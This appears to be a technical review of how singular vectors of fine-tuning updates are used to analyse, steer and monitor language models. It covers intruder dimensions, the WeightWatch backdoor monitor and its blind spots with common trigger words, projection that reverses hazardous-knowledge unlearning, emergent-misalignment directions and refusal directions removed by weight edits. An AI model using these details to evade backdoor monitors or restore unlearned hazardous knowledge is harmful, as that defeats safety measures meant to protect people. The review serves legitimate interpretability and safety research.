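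One likely reason is that pre-training leaves the weights near a minimum of the pre-training loss. The damage from a change there grows roughly with the square of its size, so scaling the change to 0.7 of its size removes about half of the damage (0.7² = 0.49). Accuracy on a well-learned task may hardly change. If this is right, weakening any large part of the update should reduce forgetting with little loss of task accuracy, whether or not that part is an intruder.

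As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a neighbouring direction that came from the original matrix and had a similar singular value, and forgetting increased. This shows that weakening a strong direction does not reduce forgetting in general, but an original direction holds knowledge from pre-training, so damage is to be expected. A closer control would weaken an equally large part of the update that had not created an intruder.

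### Strength or location

Xie and Alanwar used the spectrum of each original matrix to calculate how strong an update's leading component must be to create an intruder. Their formula extends Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's planted-direction theory, with the original weights in place of noise. Its predictions were within a factor of two of the observed threshold for 82 per cent of the matrices tested, but giving every matrix the median observed threshold of its adapter did equally well. However, the formula also predicted which matrices would have intruders in the finished model, which a single threshold cannot do.

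They then trained a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B with each layer's update capped below its threshold. Without caps, 91 per cent of the adapted matrices had intruders. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems and the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of forgetting.

| Training | Increase in perplexity | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 64.6% |
| Update capped layer by layer | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% |
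| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% |

Reducing the update by the same factor in every layer, matched to the average strength of the caps, worked about as well as setting a separate cap for each layer. Xie and Alanwar conclude that most of the benefit comes from the overall strength of the update.

Location had a clearer effect when they scaled updates beyond their trained strength. In Mistral, at twice the trained strength, adding updates to the layers above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while adding updates of equal total size to the layers below raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5. A perplexity in the thousands means that the model no longer works, so the Mistral ratio is weak evidence about ordinary forgetting. The layers may also differ in how easily any change disrupts them.

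Forgetting does not require intruders. In comparisons by Shuttleworth and colleagues, fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders, yet usually forgot more than LoRA models with similar task accuracy. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread the update's energy over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and that the strongest new direction had less than 1 per cent of the strength needed to be an intruder.

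Across LoRA training runs of RoBERTa at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relation to task accuracy. Higher learning rates increased both intruders and forgetting, so this correlation alone does not show that one caused the other. Intruders also accumulated when the team trained LoRA models on six tasks in a row. Low-rank models gained the most intruders and lost the most accuracy on earlier tasks.

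### What decides where an effect sits

The consistency of the training signal is one likely factor. Suppose a share p of the examples pushes the weights one way along a direction and the rest push equally hard the other way. The total push is then proportional to 2p − 1. A cue that is right in every example gets a push of 1 and a cue that is right in 60 per cent gets 0.2, so the consistent cue's component would have five times the strength and 25 times the energy. This estimate leaves out a great deal, including the slowing of learning once the loss is low, but it fits the difference between the review marker, which was always right and mostly in the head of the spectrum, and ordinary shortcuts, which are right only some of the time. Varying how often the marker accompanies a negative review would test this directly.

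The number of behaviours should matter because each component's output always lies along a single line. Behaviours that need different outputs from the same matrix therefore need different components. One quirk may fit in the strongest component of each matrix, but 52 biases are unlikely to. Comparing these two cases gives only weak evidence, though, because the models also differ in training data and procedure.

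The number of components in the "head" and "tail" depends on the training method. In a fully fine-tuned matrix with 896 singular values, a head of 5 per cent has 45 components, whereas the head in the AuditBench experiment was a single component. The tenth component would be in the head in one study and in the tail in the other. The intruder results instead rank the directions of W_tuned, which combines the original matrix and the update. An update's strongest component can be far too weak to appear among the leading directions of W_tuned, as happens in full fine-tuning, so finding an effect at the top of one spectrum does not predict its place in the other.

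## Steering with singular vectors and projecting them out of activations

Removing part of an update from the weights means building a new model for every test. An experimenter can instead leave the weights alone and change the activations along the directions the update writes to. This makes it possible to vary the strength of a direction or apply it only to certain tokens. How closely an activation edit approximates a weight edit depends on which matrix the direction comes from.

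### From a singular vector to an activation direction

A transformer keeps a running vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes the step for one layer as

h_new = h_old + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp.

W_attn is the output matrix of the attention block, W_mlp is the last matrix of the MLP block, and the z's are activations computed inside the two blocks. If fine-tuning changes either matrix by ΔW, the residual stream changes by ΔWz, which is the sum of the terms σᵢ(vᵢ·z)uᵢ. Each left singular vector uᵢ has the same dimension as the residual stream, so an experimenter can steer along it or project it out directly.

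SVD doesn't determine the sign of uᵢ, since flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ gives the same component. Projecting out uᵢ has the same effect with either sign, but steering along uᵢ and along −uᵢ are opposite interventions. An experimenter can choose the sign and a realistic steering strength by measuring σᵢ(vᵢ·z) on prompts where the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour. Steering far outside the range of measured values might cause a behaviour that the component itself never causes.

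Singular vectors from different matrices can overlap, and projecting overlapping directions out one at a time does not remove them all. Take u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1). Removing u₁ gives (0, 1), and removing u₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along u₁ again. Turning the directions into an orthonormal set first fixes this, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does so at every layer.

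An experimenter can also build projection into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, replace a matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − uuᵀW, which stops it from writing along u. Like projection in the activations, this also removes what the base matrix wrote along u. A constant push along u can't be built into W, because a matrix's output varies with its input. It would need a bias term, which many language models leave out.

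### Which weight changes write along a fixed direction

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine the share of attention αᵢⱼ that token i pays to token j. The value matrix W_V selects what to copy from token j, and the output matrix W_O writes it to the residual stream. With a single attention head, token i receives

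Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ.

Suppose fine-tuning adds one component, σuvᵀ, to one of these matrices. If the matrix is W_O, the component adds some multiple of u to the attention output for every token of every prompt. If it is W_V, the component adds σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v·hⱼ)W_O u, which is always a multiple of W_O u. Steering with a singular vector from a value matrix therefore requires multiplying it by W_O first. In models with several heads, each head has its own attention shares and its own block of W_O, so one component of a value update can write along as many directions as there are heads.

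In W_Q, the component changes the attention score between tokens i and j by σ(v·hᵢ)(u·kⱼ)/√d, where kⱼ is the key vector of token j and d is its dimension. Although the weights are fixed, the change depends on both tokens, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out for adapters on these matrices. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) adds that attention shifts only if the score changes by different amounts for different keys, because an equal change for all keys cancels in the softmax.

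For example, a token might attend equally to two others before an update raises the first one's attention score by 2. The attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the output changes by 0.38 times the difference between the two tokens' contributions. On another prompt the two tokens are different, so the output moves in a different direction, and no single vector in the residual stream represents the update.

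*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves both halves of this for linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. In the paper's experiments too, rank-one updates to value or output matrices produced shifts along exactly one direction. Query and key updates produced shifts along more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When training could change all four matrices, the query and key updates contributed to the result, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output updates. Tests along write directions alone can therefore miss some of what an update does.

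### Constant and varying strength

The strength of each component of an output matrix still depends on the input, so *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as a sum of conditional steering vectors. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes rank-one adapters in image generators the same way.

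In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the variation matters in models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that one amplified component per matrix could be enough in this setting. They froze a base model, added one trainable vector to the output of each chosen layer, and trained these vectors to imitate the reinforcement-learned version of the model. Each vector was the same for every token and prompt, yet on most tasks the vectors recovered over 85 per cent of the gain.

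When the team intervened at a single layer, fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, where LoRA and full updates to the same layer still worked. Keeping a single direction but letting its strength depend on the token helped at all four late layers they tried. A control with the same number of parameters but constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. A singular vector from a late layer may therefore fail as a steering vector even though the model relies on it, because the update uses it only for some tokens.

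Adila and colleagues made the whole intervention depend on the input. They trained a linear function of the activations at the end of each block, and its average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning with 0.04 per cent of the parameters. They also identify a limit, which arises because a block outputs x + F(x), where x is the activation that bypasses the MLP and F(x) is what the MLP adds. Fine-tuning the last MLP matrix changes only F(x), while steering at the end of the block acts on the sum. If x and F(x) lie along the same line, linear steering cannot change one without the other.

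### WeightWatch

WeightWatch, the method that Zhong and Raghunathan introduced in *Watch the Weights*, uses singular vectors mainly for monitoring. It looks for inputs that set off something unusual in a fine-tuned model, without any examples of the unusual behaviour:

1. For every layer, compute ΔW for the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix, and take the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each.
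2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each of these 40 directions per layer, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation of any token.
3. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for user and assistant tokens and skip the last three layers. This gives 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model. The cosine similarity measures how much of u is in the residual stream, whichever part of the model added it, so a high value may come from somewhere other than the fine-tuned component.

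If a new conversation is of the same kind as those already seen, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n conversations by their similarity to a direction. It therefore has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum, which would be a false alarm. With t ranges, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or about 10 per cent for 45,000 conversations and two ranges for each of 1,160 directions. The actual rates were below 1 per cent, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same few conversations.

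The main tests used Llama 2 models with backdoors, which made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves and took the others from published work. The table shows percentages, and those in the last four rows are averages over several models.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
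|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Combination of words | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | Phrase giving the year | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | Phrase about OpenAI | 97.0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Full fine-tuning | Combination of words | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | Any one of several words | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.60 |
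| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One short string | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93 to 100 per cent, but the LoRA model with several alternative triggers falls far below that range. Two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats, so the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. Repeating the run with rarer words raised the figures to 53 and 70 per cent, which suggests that common words were only part of the problem.

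The directions of the change carry information that its size does not. A simpler monitor measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's. On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, it caught between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught 98.7 to 100 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that safety training and the backdoor both move the activations, and that a single measure of size cannot distinguish the two.

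### Recognising a trigger and causing the behaviour

In one of these five models, Zhong and Raghunathan show a direction that cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request is harmful. It is the twelfth singular vector of the layer 4 attention output matrix (their label ends in 11 because they count from zero). An auditor who kept only the ten strongest components would have discarded it. Monitoring 20 directions per matrix worked here because it did not depend on their exact order.

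A direction can detect a trigger without causing the behaviour that follows. For backdoors, the abstract's claim that the method "stops up to 100% of attacks" means that the monitor flags the input and the system can reject it. The detection results don't show whether the model would have behaved differently without the direction.

The difference matters because, in the training checkpoints, the update responded to the trigger before the behaviour was fully in place. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor matured at around step 250. At step 100, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for models with single-word or combination triggers, and 71 to 84 per cent for models with several alternative triggers.

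Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this more directly by examining the updates to matrices that read from the residual stream. The right singular vectors of these updates are the input directions the update responds to, and they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it aligned with them. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, triggers included, with normal answers, even though it activated no backdoor there. The ranking showed that fine-tuning had made the update respond to the trigger, but only running the model could show whether the trigger changed its behaviour.

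Zhong and Raghunathan don't report a control with random directions. Such a control is needed because adding the same trigger to every prompt shifts their activations in a similar way. If that shift is large compared with the normal spread of activations, almost any direction will separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Their closest comparison takes singular vectors from the fine-tuned matrix itself instead of from ΔW. With these vectors, the monitor flagged all triggered prompts in two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, 41 per cent in another and 6 to 7 per cent in the remaining two, at a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent. Subtracting the base model therefore mattered in three models, but this comparison doesn't show how well random directions would have worked.

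### Labelling directions by what excites them

WeightWatch can also help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten conversations from each end of the range and summarised in at most ten words what they had in common.

The labels sometimes matched behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions whose labels mentioned emojis, compared with two in Llama and one in OLMo, and it also used emojis most often, in half of its answers to prompts that invited them. But OLMo used them in 26 per cent of answers and Llama in 6 per cent, even though Llama had one more emoji direction. The number of directions for a topic also did not follow the topic's share of the training data. Politics made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the examples sampled from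 OLMo's two fine-tuning datasets but appeared in no label, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 per cent and appeared in three.

A label can also mislead. Of the ten conversations that the labelling model read for one direction in Llama, two were about Chinese politics, including the most extreme one. The other eight covered programming, Japanese, a menu and the First World War. These experiments did not remove or amplify any labelled direction, so the labels remain hypotheses about what each direction does.

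### Projecting out the effects of unlearning

The interventions in *Watch the Weights* concern unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge from a model. When an input pushed the activations outside their normal range along some direction, Zhong and Raghunathan projected that direction out for the rest of the answer.

One model, Zephyr-RMU, had been trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Its score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge in biology, fell from 63.7 to 31.2 after unlearning and rose to 56.2 with projection, which reversed 77 per cent of the loss. Projection barely changed the unlearned model's score on the MMLU exam, which went from 57.1 to 57.0. This recovery required a sensitive threshold, at which 8.54 per cent of ordinary conversations also triggered the projection. At a stricter threshold, with 0.94 per cent false alarms, the WMDP-Bio score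 rose only to 39.7.

Projection only partly restored the knowledge of a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The model could name the series again, but it attributed the books to R. L. Stine and made up facts about their world. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this model, which was trained on text with altered facts, had changed more deeply. The unlearning method used on Zephyr instead trains the model to move its activations towards one fixed vector whenever a hazardous topic comes up, and a projection can undo that kind of change.

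In these two models, a higher detection rate did not mean that projection worked better. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of the answers about Harry Potter, but projecting out the flagged directions did not restore the knowledge. In Zephyr, the monitor flagged only 36 per cent of the answers on hazardous topics, but projection worked well once the threshold was looser.

### A direction taken from activations

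Computing singular vectors requires no examples of the behaviour. When examples are available, a direct way to find a direction is to take the mean activation over answers that show the behaviour and subtract the mean over answers that don't. This mean difference is the standard choice in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

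In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, took the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers at each of the 48 layers, and added one of these vectors to the activations of the original chat model. Steering at any layer from 12 to 31 produced misaligned answers, and steering in the middle of the network made up to 50 per cent of answers misaligned. An answer counted as misaligned only if GPT-4o also judged it coherent.

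For the projection test, they took the direction from a smaller fine-tune with nine rank-one adapters. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model tested | Direction projected out | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Its own, a different one for each layer | 11.25 | 0 |
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Its own, the same one at every layer | 11.25 | 1 |
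| Extreme sports, 336 adapters | Taken from the medical model | 20.2 | 4.5 |

The last row is the most informative. Its direction came from a model with different training data and a much smaller update, so it cannot have worked just by fitting quirks of the model it was tested on. Together, the two tests show that adding the direction is enough to make the chat model misaligned, and that the fine-tuned models' misalignment largely depends on it.

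### The write direction of the same update

Turner and Soligo also trained a model with a single rank-one adapter on one MLP output matrix. The adapter's write vector b is the only left singular vector of its update. It too caused misalignment, but it was nearly perpendicular to the mean difference at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. For comparison, two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

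Removing the mean difference from b reduced misalignment by 30 per cent, even though it takes away only 0.16 per cent of b's squared length (0.04² = 0.0016). Projecting the mean difference out of the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76 per cent, and doing so at every layer reduced it by 98 per cent. A direction can therefore matter to the behaviour while making up a tiny share of what the update writes. SVD would not reveal this, because the update has a single component, which SVD cannot split into the part that affects the behaviour and the rest.

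The effects of the two vectors seem to become more similar in later layers. When Turner and Soligo steered with each one separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors. A low cosine between a singular vector and a known behavioural direction is therefore poor evidence that the singular vector is irrelevant.

### Where the misalignment direction fails to transfer

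A mean difference captures every difference between the two sets of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that these can include differences in content and style, and uses its direction only as a starting point for tracing. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the format of the training data has a large effect.

In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Projecting the insecure-code direction out of the medical model increased misalignment, while projecting out the medical model's own direction reduced it. In a Qwen model, training on the same medical advice rewritten as code produced a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.46 to the one from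 the original advice, so the direction reflected the format as well as the harmful content.

These results limit the claim of Soligo and colleagues that different misaligned models converge on similar representations. The direction does transfer among their medical, sports and financial datasets, but these all consist of people asking for advice. Transferring a direction between model families is even harder. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), transferred directions reduced misaligned behaviour, but random directions reduced it about as much.

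### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

A successful projection shows that the model depends on a direction at that point in training. Glass and colleagues examined what happens when training continues. In five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for answering briefly. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in one copy of each model, editing the matrices that write to the residual stream, and strengthened the brevity direction in another copy. They then trained the edited models on ordinary data, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives averages over the five models.

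| Measure | Original | Edited | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Length of brief answers, tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69 per cent of the effect on refusals, although only about one training example in a thousand was a refusal. The edit itself stayed almost intact. The team measured how much of each direction's original strength had returned to the writing matrices, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the value never reached 0.02. Training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit as a whole.

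Across the 20 runs, recovery of the behaviour did not correlate significantly with recovery of the direction (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32). This is weak evidence by itself, because recovery of the direction hardly varied and the runs came from only five models. The result for SOLAR-10.7B is more persuasive. It refused 60 per cent of harmful requests originally, 4 per cent after the edit and 62 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning restored less than 2 per cent of the direction.

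Glass and colleagues conclude that the models found another way to produce the behaviour, but they did not trace it. Training changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as along random ones, in a pattern almost perpendicular to what the edit had deleted. The matrices may therefore have learned to write along that direction in response to different inputs. A small weight change specific to harmful requests could have a large effect on those requests but barely change a measure of total strength. Projecting the direction out again after training would test this, but the team did not try it. They also measured only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so changes in queries and keys could have contributed.

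A finding that a direction is important therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. A direction that was necessary before further training may not be necessary afterwards, even if the weights along it look the same.

### Other directions that work as well

Turner and Soligo found two nearly perpendicular directions that both caused misalignment. Cai and colleagues searched systematically for such alternatives in models with steering vectors trained to imitate reinforcement learning. They trained one vector for each chosen layer and froze this first set. They then trained a second set perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on, testing each set by itself.

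On a science benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set of vectors reached a raw accuracy of 67.5 per cent. The eighth set reached 62.0 per cent, even though each of its vectors was perpendicular to the seven earlier vectors at the same layer. In all the models, the first set did best and later sets generally did worse, but the decline was smaller in larger models.

This is not very surprising, because the model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so excluding seven directions leaves 1,529 for training to search, and later layers can turn different inputs into similar outputs. The alternatives are still far from arbitrary, because training had to find them. When the team repeated the procedure with teachers trained in different ways, the first vectors from the different teachers resembled each other more than they resembled later vectors, and the same was true further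 down the order.

Both tests give weaker evidence when more than one direction can produce the behaviour. The direction that worked for steering may not be the one the fine-tuned model uses, and a direction it does use may seem unnecessary when projected out because others are enough without it. Projecting out several directions together helps with the second problem.

Cai and colleagues also compared their steering vectors with the directions in which the base model's activations vary most. The top 10 per cent of these directions held only 1 to 2 per cent of the steering vectors' energy, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector. Training hardly improved accuracy when the team confined the vectors to the top 30 per cent of directions, so the directions that dominate the activations did not control the reasoning in these models.

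## Choosing matched controls

A direction can pass an intervention test for reasons unrelated to that direction. Any change of the same size might have had the same effect, or the update might have been too strong, so that weakening any part of it would have helped. Each explanation predicts the effect of some other intervention, so running that intervention as a control tests the explanation.

### How to build each control

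In the table, ‖A‖ is the norm of a matrix A (the square root of its energy), r is the number of components in ΔW, and k is the number of those components in the head. E is the update after the edit being tested, for example ΔW with its tail removed.

| Explanation to rule out | Control | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of this size would do it | Random update | G·‖ΔW‖/‖G‖, where G has independent Gaussian entries |
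| Any change with this spectrum would do it | Real singular values, random directions | Σσᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, where the p's and the q's are random orthonormal sets |
| The head is merely larger | Equal-energy subset | Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over a set S outside the head whose energy equals the head's |
| A smaller update is enough | Uniform shrinking | cΔW, with c = ‖E‖/‖ΔW‖ |
| Any truncation works | Random-k | Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over k components drawn at random |
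| Any truncation works | Bottom-k | Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over i = r − k + 1 to r |
| Any reweighting works | Random reweighting | The same multipliers, assigned to random components |
| Any push of this strength works | Random steering direction | h + cx, where x is a random unit vector |
| The result is a fluke of one training run | Second seed | The same edit applied to the update from a second run |

These controls leave the training data alone, unlike the swapped preference pairs and scrambled text used to interpret spectra.

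Matching one property often unbalances another. In the earlier invented matrix, with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, the strongest component has an energy of 100. An equal-energy subset of weak components needs 100 of them, so its rank is 100 instead of 1. Amplifying one weak component tenfold would match both rank and energy, but that component would then act at ten times its trained strength. Random-k, which Sun and Troitskii used alongside bottom-k in their work on shortcuts, matches the head's number of components but usually keeps less energy.

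Tian and colleagues edited LoRA adapters by strengthening some components and weakening others. One version of their method chose the components by the size of the loss gradient, and the control applied the same multipliers to randomly chosen components. Over eight combinations of model and task, the random version scored higher than the gradient version in four, lower in two and the same in two. Without this control, the gradient version's small gains over the unedited adapter could have been mistaken for evidence that the gradient had found the important components. The team also kept the sum of the singular values fixed, to exclude gains from rescaling the whole adapter, but the energy (the sum of their squares) could still change. For example, changing singular values of 3 and 1 to 4 and 0 keeps the sum at 4 but raises the energy from 10 to 16.

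The directions of a fine-tuning update change from one training run to another. Altaf trained each of two models on instructions twice, with different seeds and data samples. The 16 strongest output directions of the two runs had a subspace overlap of 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.51 in SmolLM2-360M, where 1 means the same subspace. Component 3 of one run may therefore not match component 3 of the other. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure on a second run, including the choice of component, and check whether the behavioural result recurs.

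### Random updates of the real size

Altaf tested whether the size or the singular values of the post-training update could alone explain its effect on Qwen3-0.6B. For every attention and MLP matrix, Altaf drew a random update with the same norm as the real one and added it to the base model. In another version, Altaf kept the real singular values and randomised only the directions. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

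| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answers cut off by the length limit (%) | Accuracy on finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5 | 5 | 63 |
| Base + Gaussian update, two draws | 4.1 and 4.8 | 29–59 | 7–8 |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8 | 29–59 | 7–8 |
| Instruction-tuned (base + real update) | 64.5 | – | 66 |
| Instruction-tuned + Gaussian update | 11.9 | 72 | 28 |

The random updates are the same size as the real one, and one of them also has exactly the same spectrum. The real update produced a working assistant while the random ones ruined the model, so the difference must come from the directions. Some answers were cut off, but that explains only part of the collapse, since even the finished answers were rarely right.

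The experiment also undermines an argument that post-training is superficial. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cited as evidence that post-training barely changed the effective rank of whole weight matrices. In one key matrix of Qwen3-14B, for instance, it was 935 both before and after. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13 per cent and the random ones by about 0.5 per cent. Effective rank barely changes even when the model loses nearly all of its arithmetic ability, so a small change in it cannot show that post-training was superficial.

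Random directions are still a lenient control for a claim about particular components, because they discard everything learned in fine-tuning. A stricter control would keep the singular values and both sets of singular vectors but shuffle how the vectors pair up, giving Σσᵢuᵢvⱼᵀ, where j is a random reordering of i. This update would respond to the same input directions and write along the same output directions as the real one, but it would match inputs to the wrong outputs.

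### Shrinking the whole update

Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit called Timber, which keeps the strongest components of ΔW up to its effective rank and multiplies the rest by a factor λ below 1. They intended it to move the model slightly back towards its base, which tends to give more varied answers, without losing what post-training added. In Qwen3-0.6B, the edit leaves 83 per cent of the components unchanged, and the components it shrinks hold only 1.1 per cent of the energy.

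Altaf compared Timber with two larger edits. The first put the cutoff at the stable rank, which leaves 59 per cent of the energy in the tail, and halved that tail. The second multiplied the whole update to each matrix by a factor, averaging 0.75, that gave it the same norm as the first edit did. The table shows changes in percentage points on GSM8K, with 95 per cent intervals. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight is. The unedited model scored 62.3 per cent on pass@1 and 85.1 per cent on pass@8.

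| Edit | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| Tail beyond the stable rank × 0.5 | +0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | +1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.2) |

Uniform shrinking did better on pass@1 than an edit of matched size that spared the leading directions, and their intervals do not overlap. The spectral cutoff therefore added nothing on this benchmark. On pass@8, the two edits are too close to tell which is better.

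A control can match an edit in the size of the update that remains or in the size of the part removed. Halving a tail with 59 per cent of the energy leaves 75 per cent of the update's norm, but the part removed has a norm of 0.5 × √0.59, or 38 per cent of the original. Multiplying the whole update by 0.75 leaves the same norm but removes only 25 per cent. This uniform edit therefore left the weights closer to the fully tuned model, which may have helped it. A further run with a factor of about 0.62 would match the amount removed.

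The comparison also does not show which part of the update was too strong. Uniform shrinking weakened the head more and the tail less than the tail edit did, and either difference could explain its better score. Testing three edits that each leave 90 per cent of the norm would help distinguish these explanations: multiplying the head by 0.74, the tail by 0.82, or the whole update by 0.90. If weakening only the head gave the best score, the excess strength would be in the leading directions.

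Other evidence suggests that uniform shrinking should be a standard control. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled down instruction-tuning updates in several model families and sizes. The models improved on classic language tasks presented with a few worked examples but lost some of their ability to follow instructions. A spectral edit that weakens the update might produce the same gains whichever directions it selects.

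### How directions can matter when the cutoff does not

The random updates show that an update's directions matter, while the shrinking experiment shows no benefit from choosing them by singular value. These results are compatible because shrinking an update keeps all its directions. For example, the second-order formula of David and colleagues gives the gain from applying a fraction α of an update as αb − α²c/2. If the real update has slope b = 10 and curvature c = 15, applying all of it gains 2.5 and applying three-quarters of it gains 3.3. A random update with the same curvature has a slope near zero, because its directions are unrelated to the task, so applying all of it loses about 7.5. In this example, the real update helps because of its directions, but it would help more if it were somewhat smaller.

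The result seems to be the opposite on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions, where both large edits tended to lower accuracy. Altaf also used a stronger tail edit (λ = 0.2) on this benchmark.

| Edit | Accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy | Pass@4 (%) | Unfinished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | – | 46.6 | 3.5 |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 26.9 | +0.9 (−2.1 to 4.0) | 46.0 | 3.8 |
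| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 26.4 | +0.4 (−2.5 to 3.5) | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Timber, λ = 0.8 | 26.9 | +0.9 (−2.0 to 3.9) | 47.0 | 3.4 |
| Tail beyond the stable rank × 0.2 | 21.3 | −4.6 (−9.3 to 0.2) | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| Whole update, shrunk to the same size | 22.9 | −3.1 (−7.1 to 0.9) | 54.0 | 8.7 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the unedited model is hardly better than chance and has little scientific ability for an edit to remove. Much of the apparent loss comes from answers that never finish. Among finished answers, the uniformly shrunk model was right about 25 per cent of the time and the unedited one about 27 per cent. The rise in pass@4 is not clear evidence of improvement either, because a model can raise this score just by varying its answers more. Four independent random guesses would include the right option 68 per cent of the time. A change in accuracy on GSM8K is better evidence of a change in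 ability, because the model can solve most of those problems.

### The case for Timber

Altaf tested one small model, while Wu and colleagues tested seven with up to 30 billion parameters. The evaluations also differed in other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Altaf |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Five in the main average, plus AIME 2024 and HumanEval | GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond |
| Mode | Without and with extended reasoning | Without only |
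| Length limit on GPQA, without extended reasoning | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Answers per GPQA question for Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 8 unedited, 4 edited |
| GPQA accuracy, unedited Qwen3-0.6B | 23.7% | 25.9% |
| GPQA accuracy, best Timber setting | 28.8% | 26.9% |

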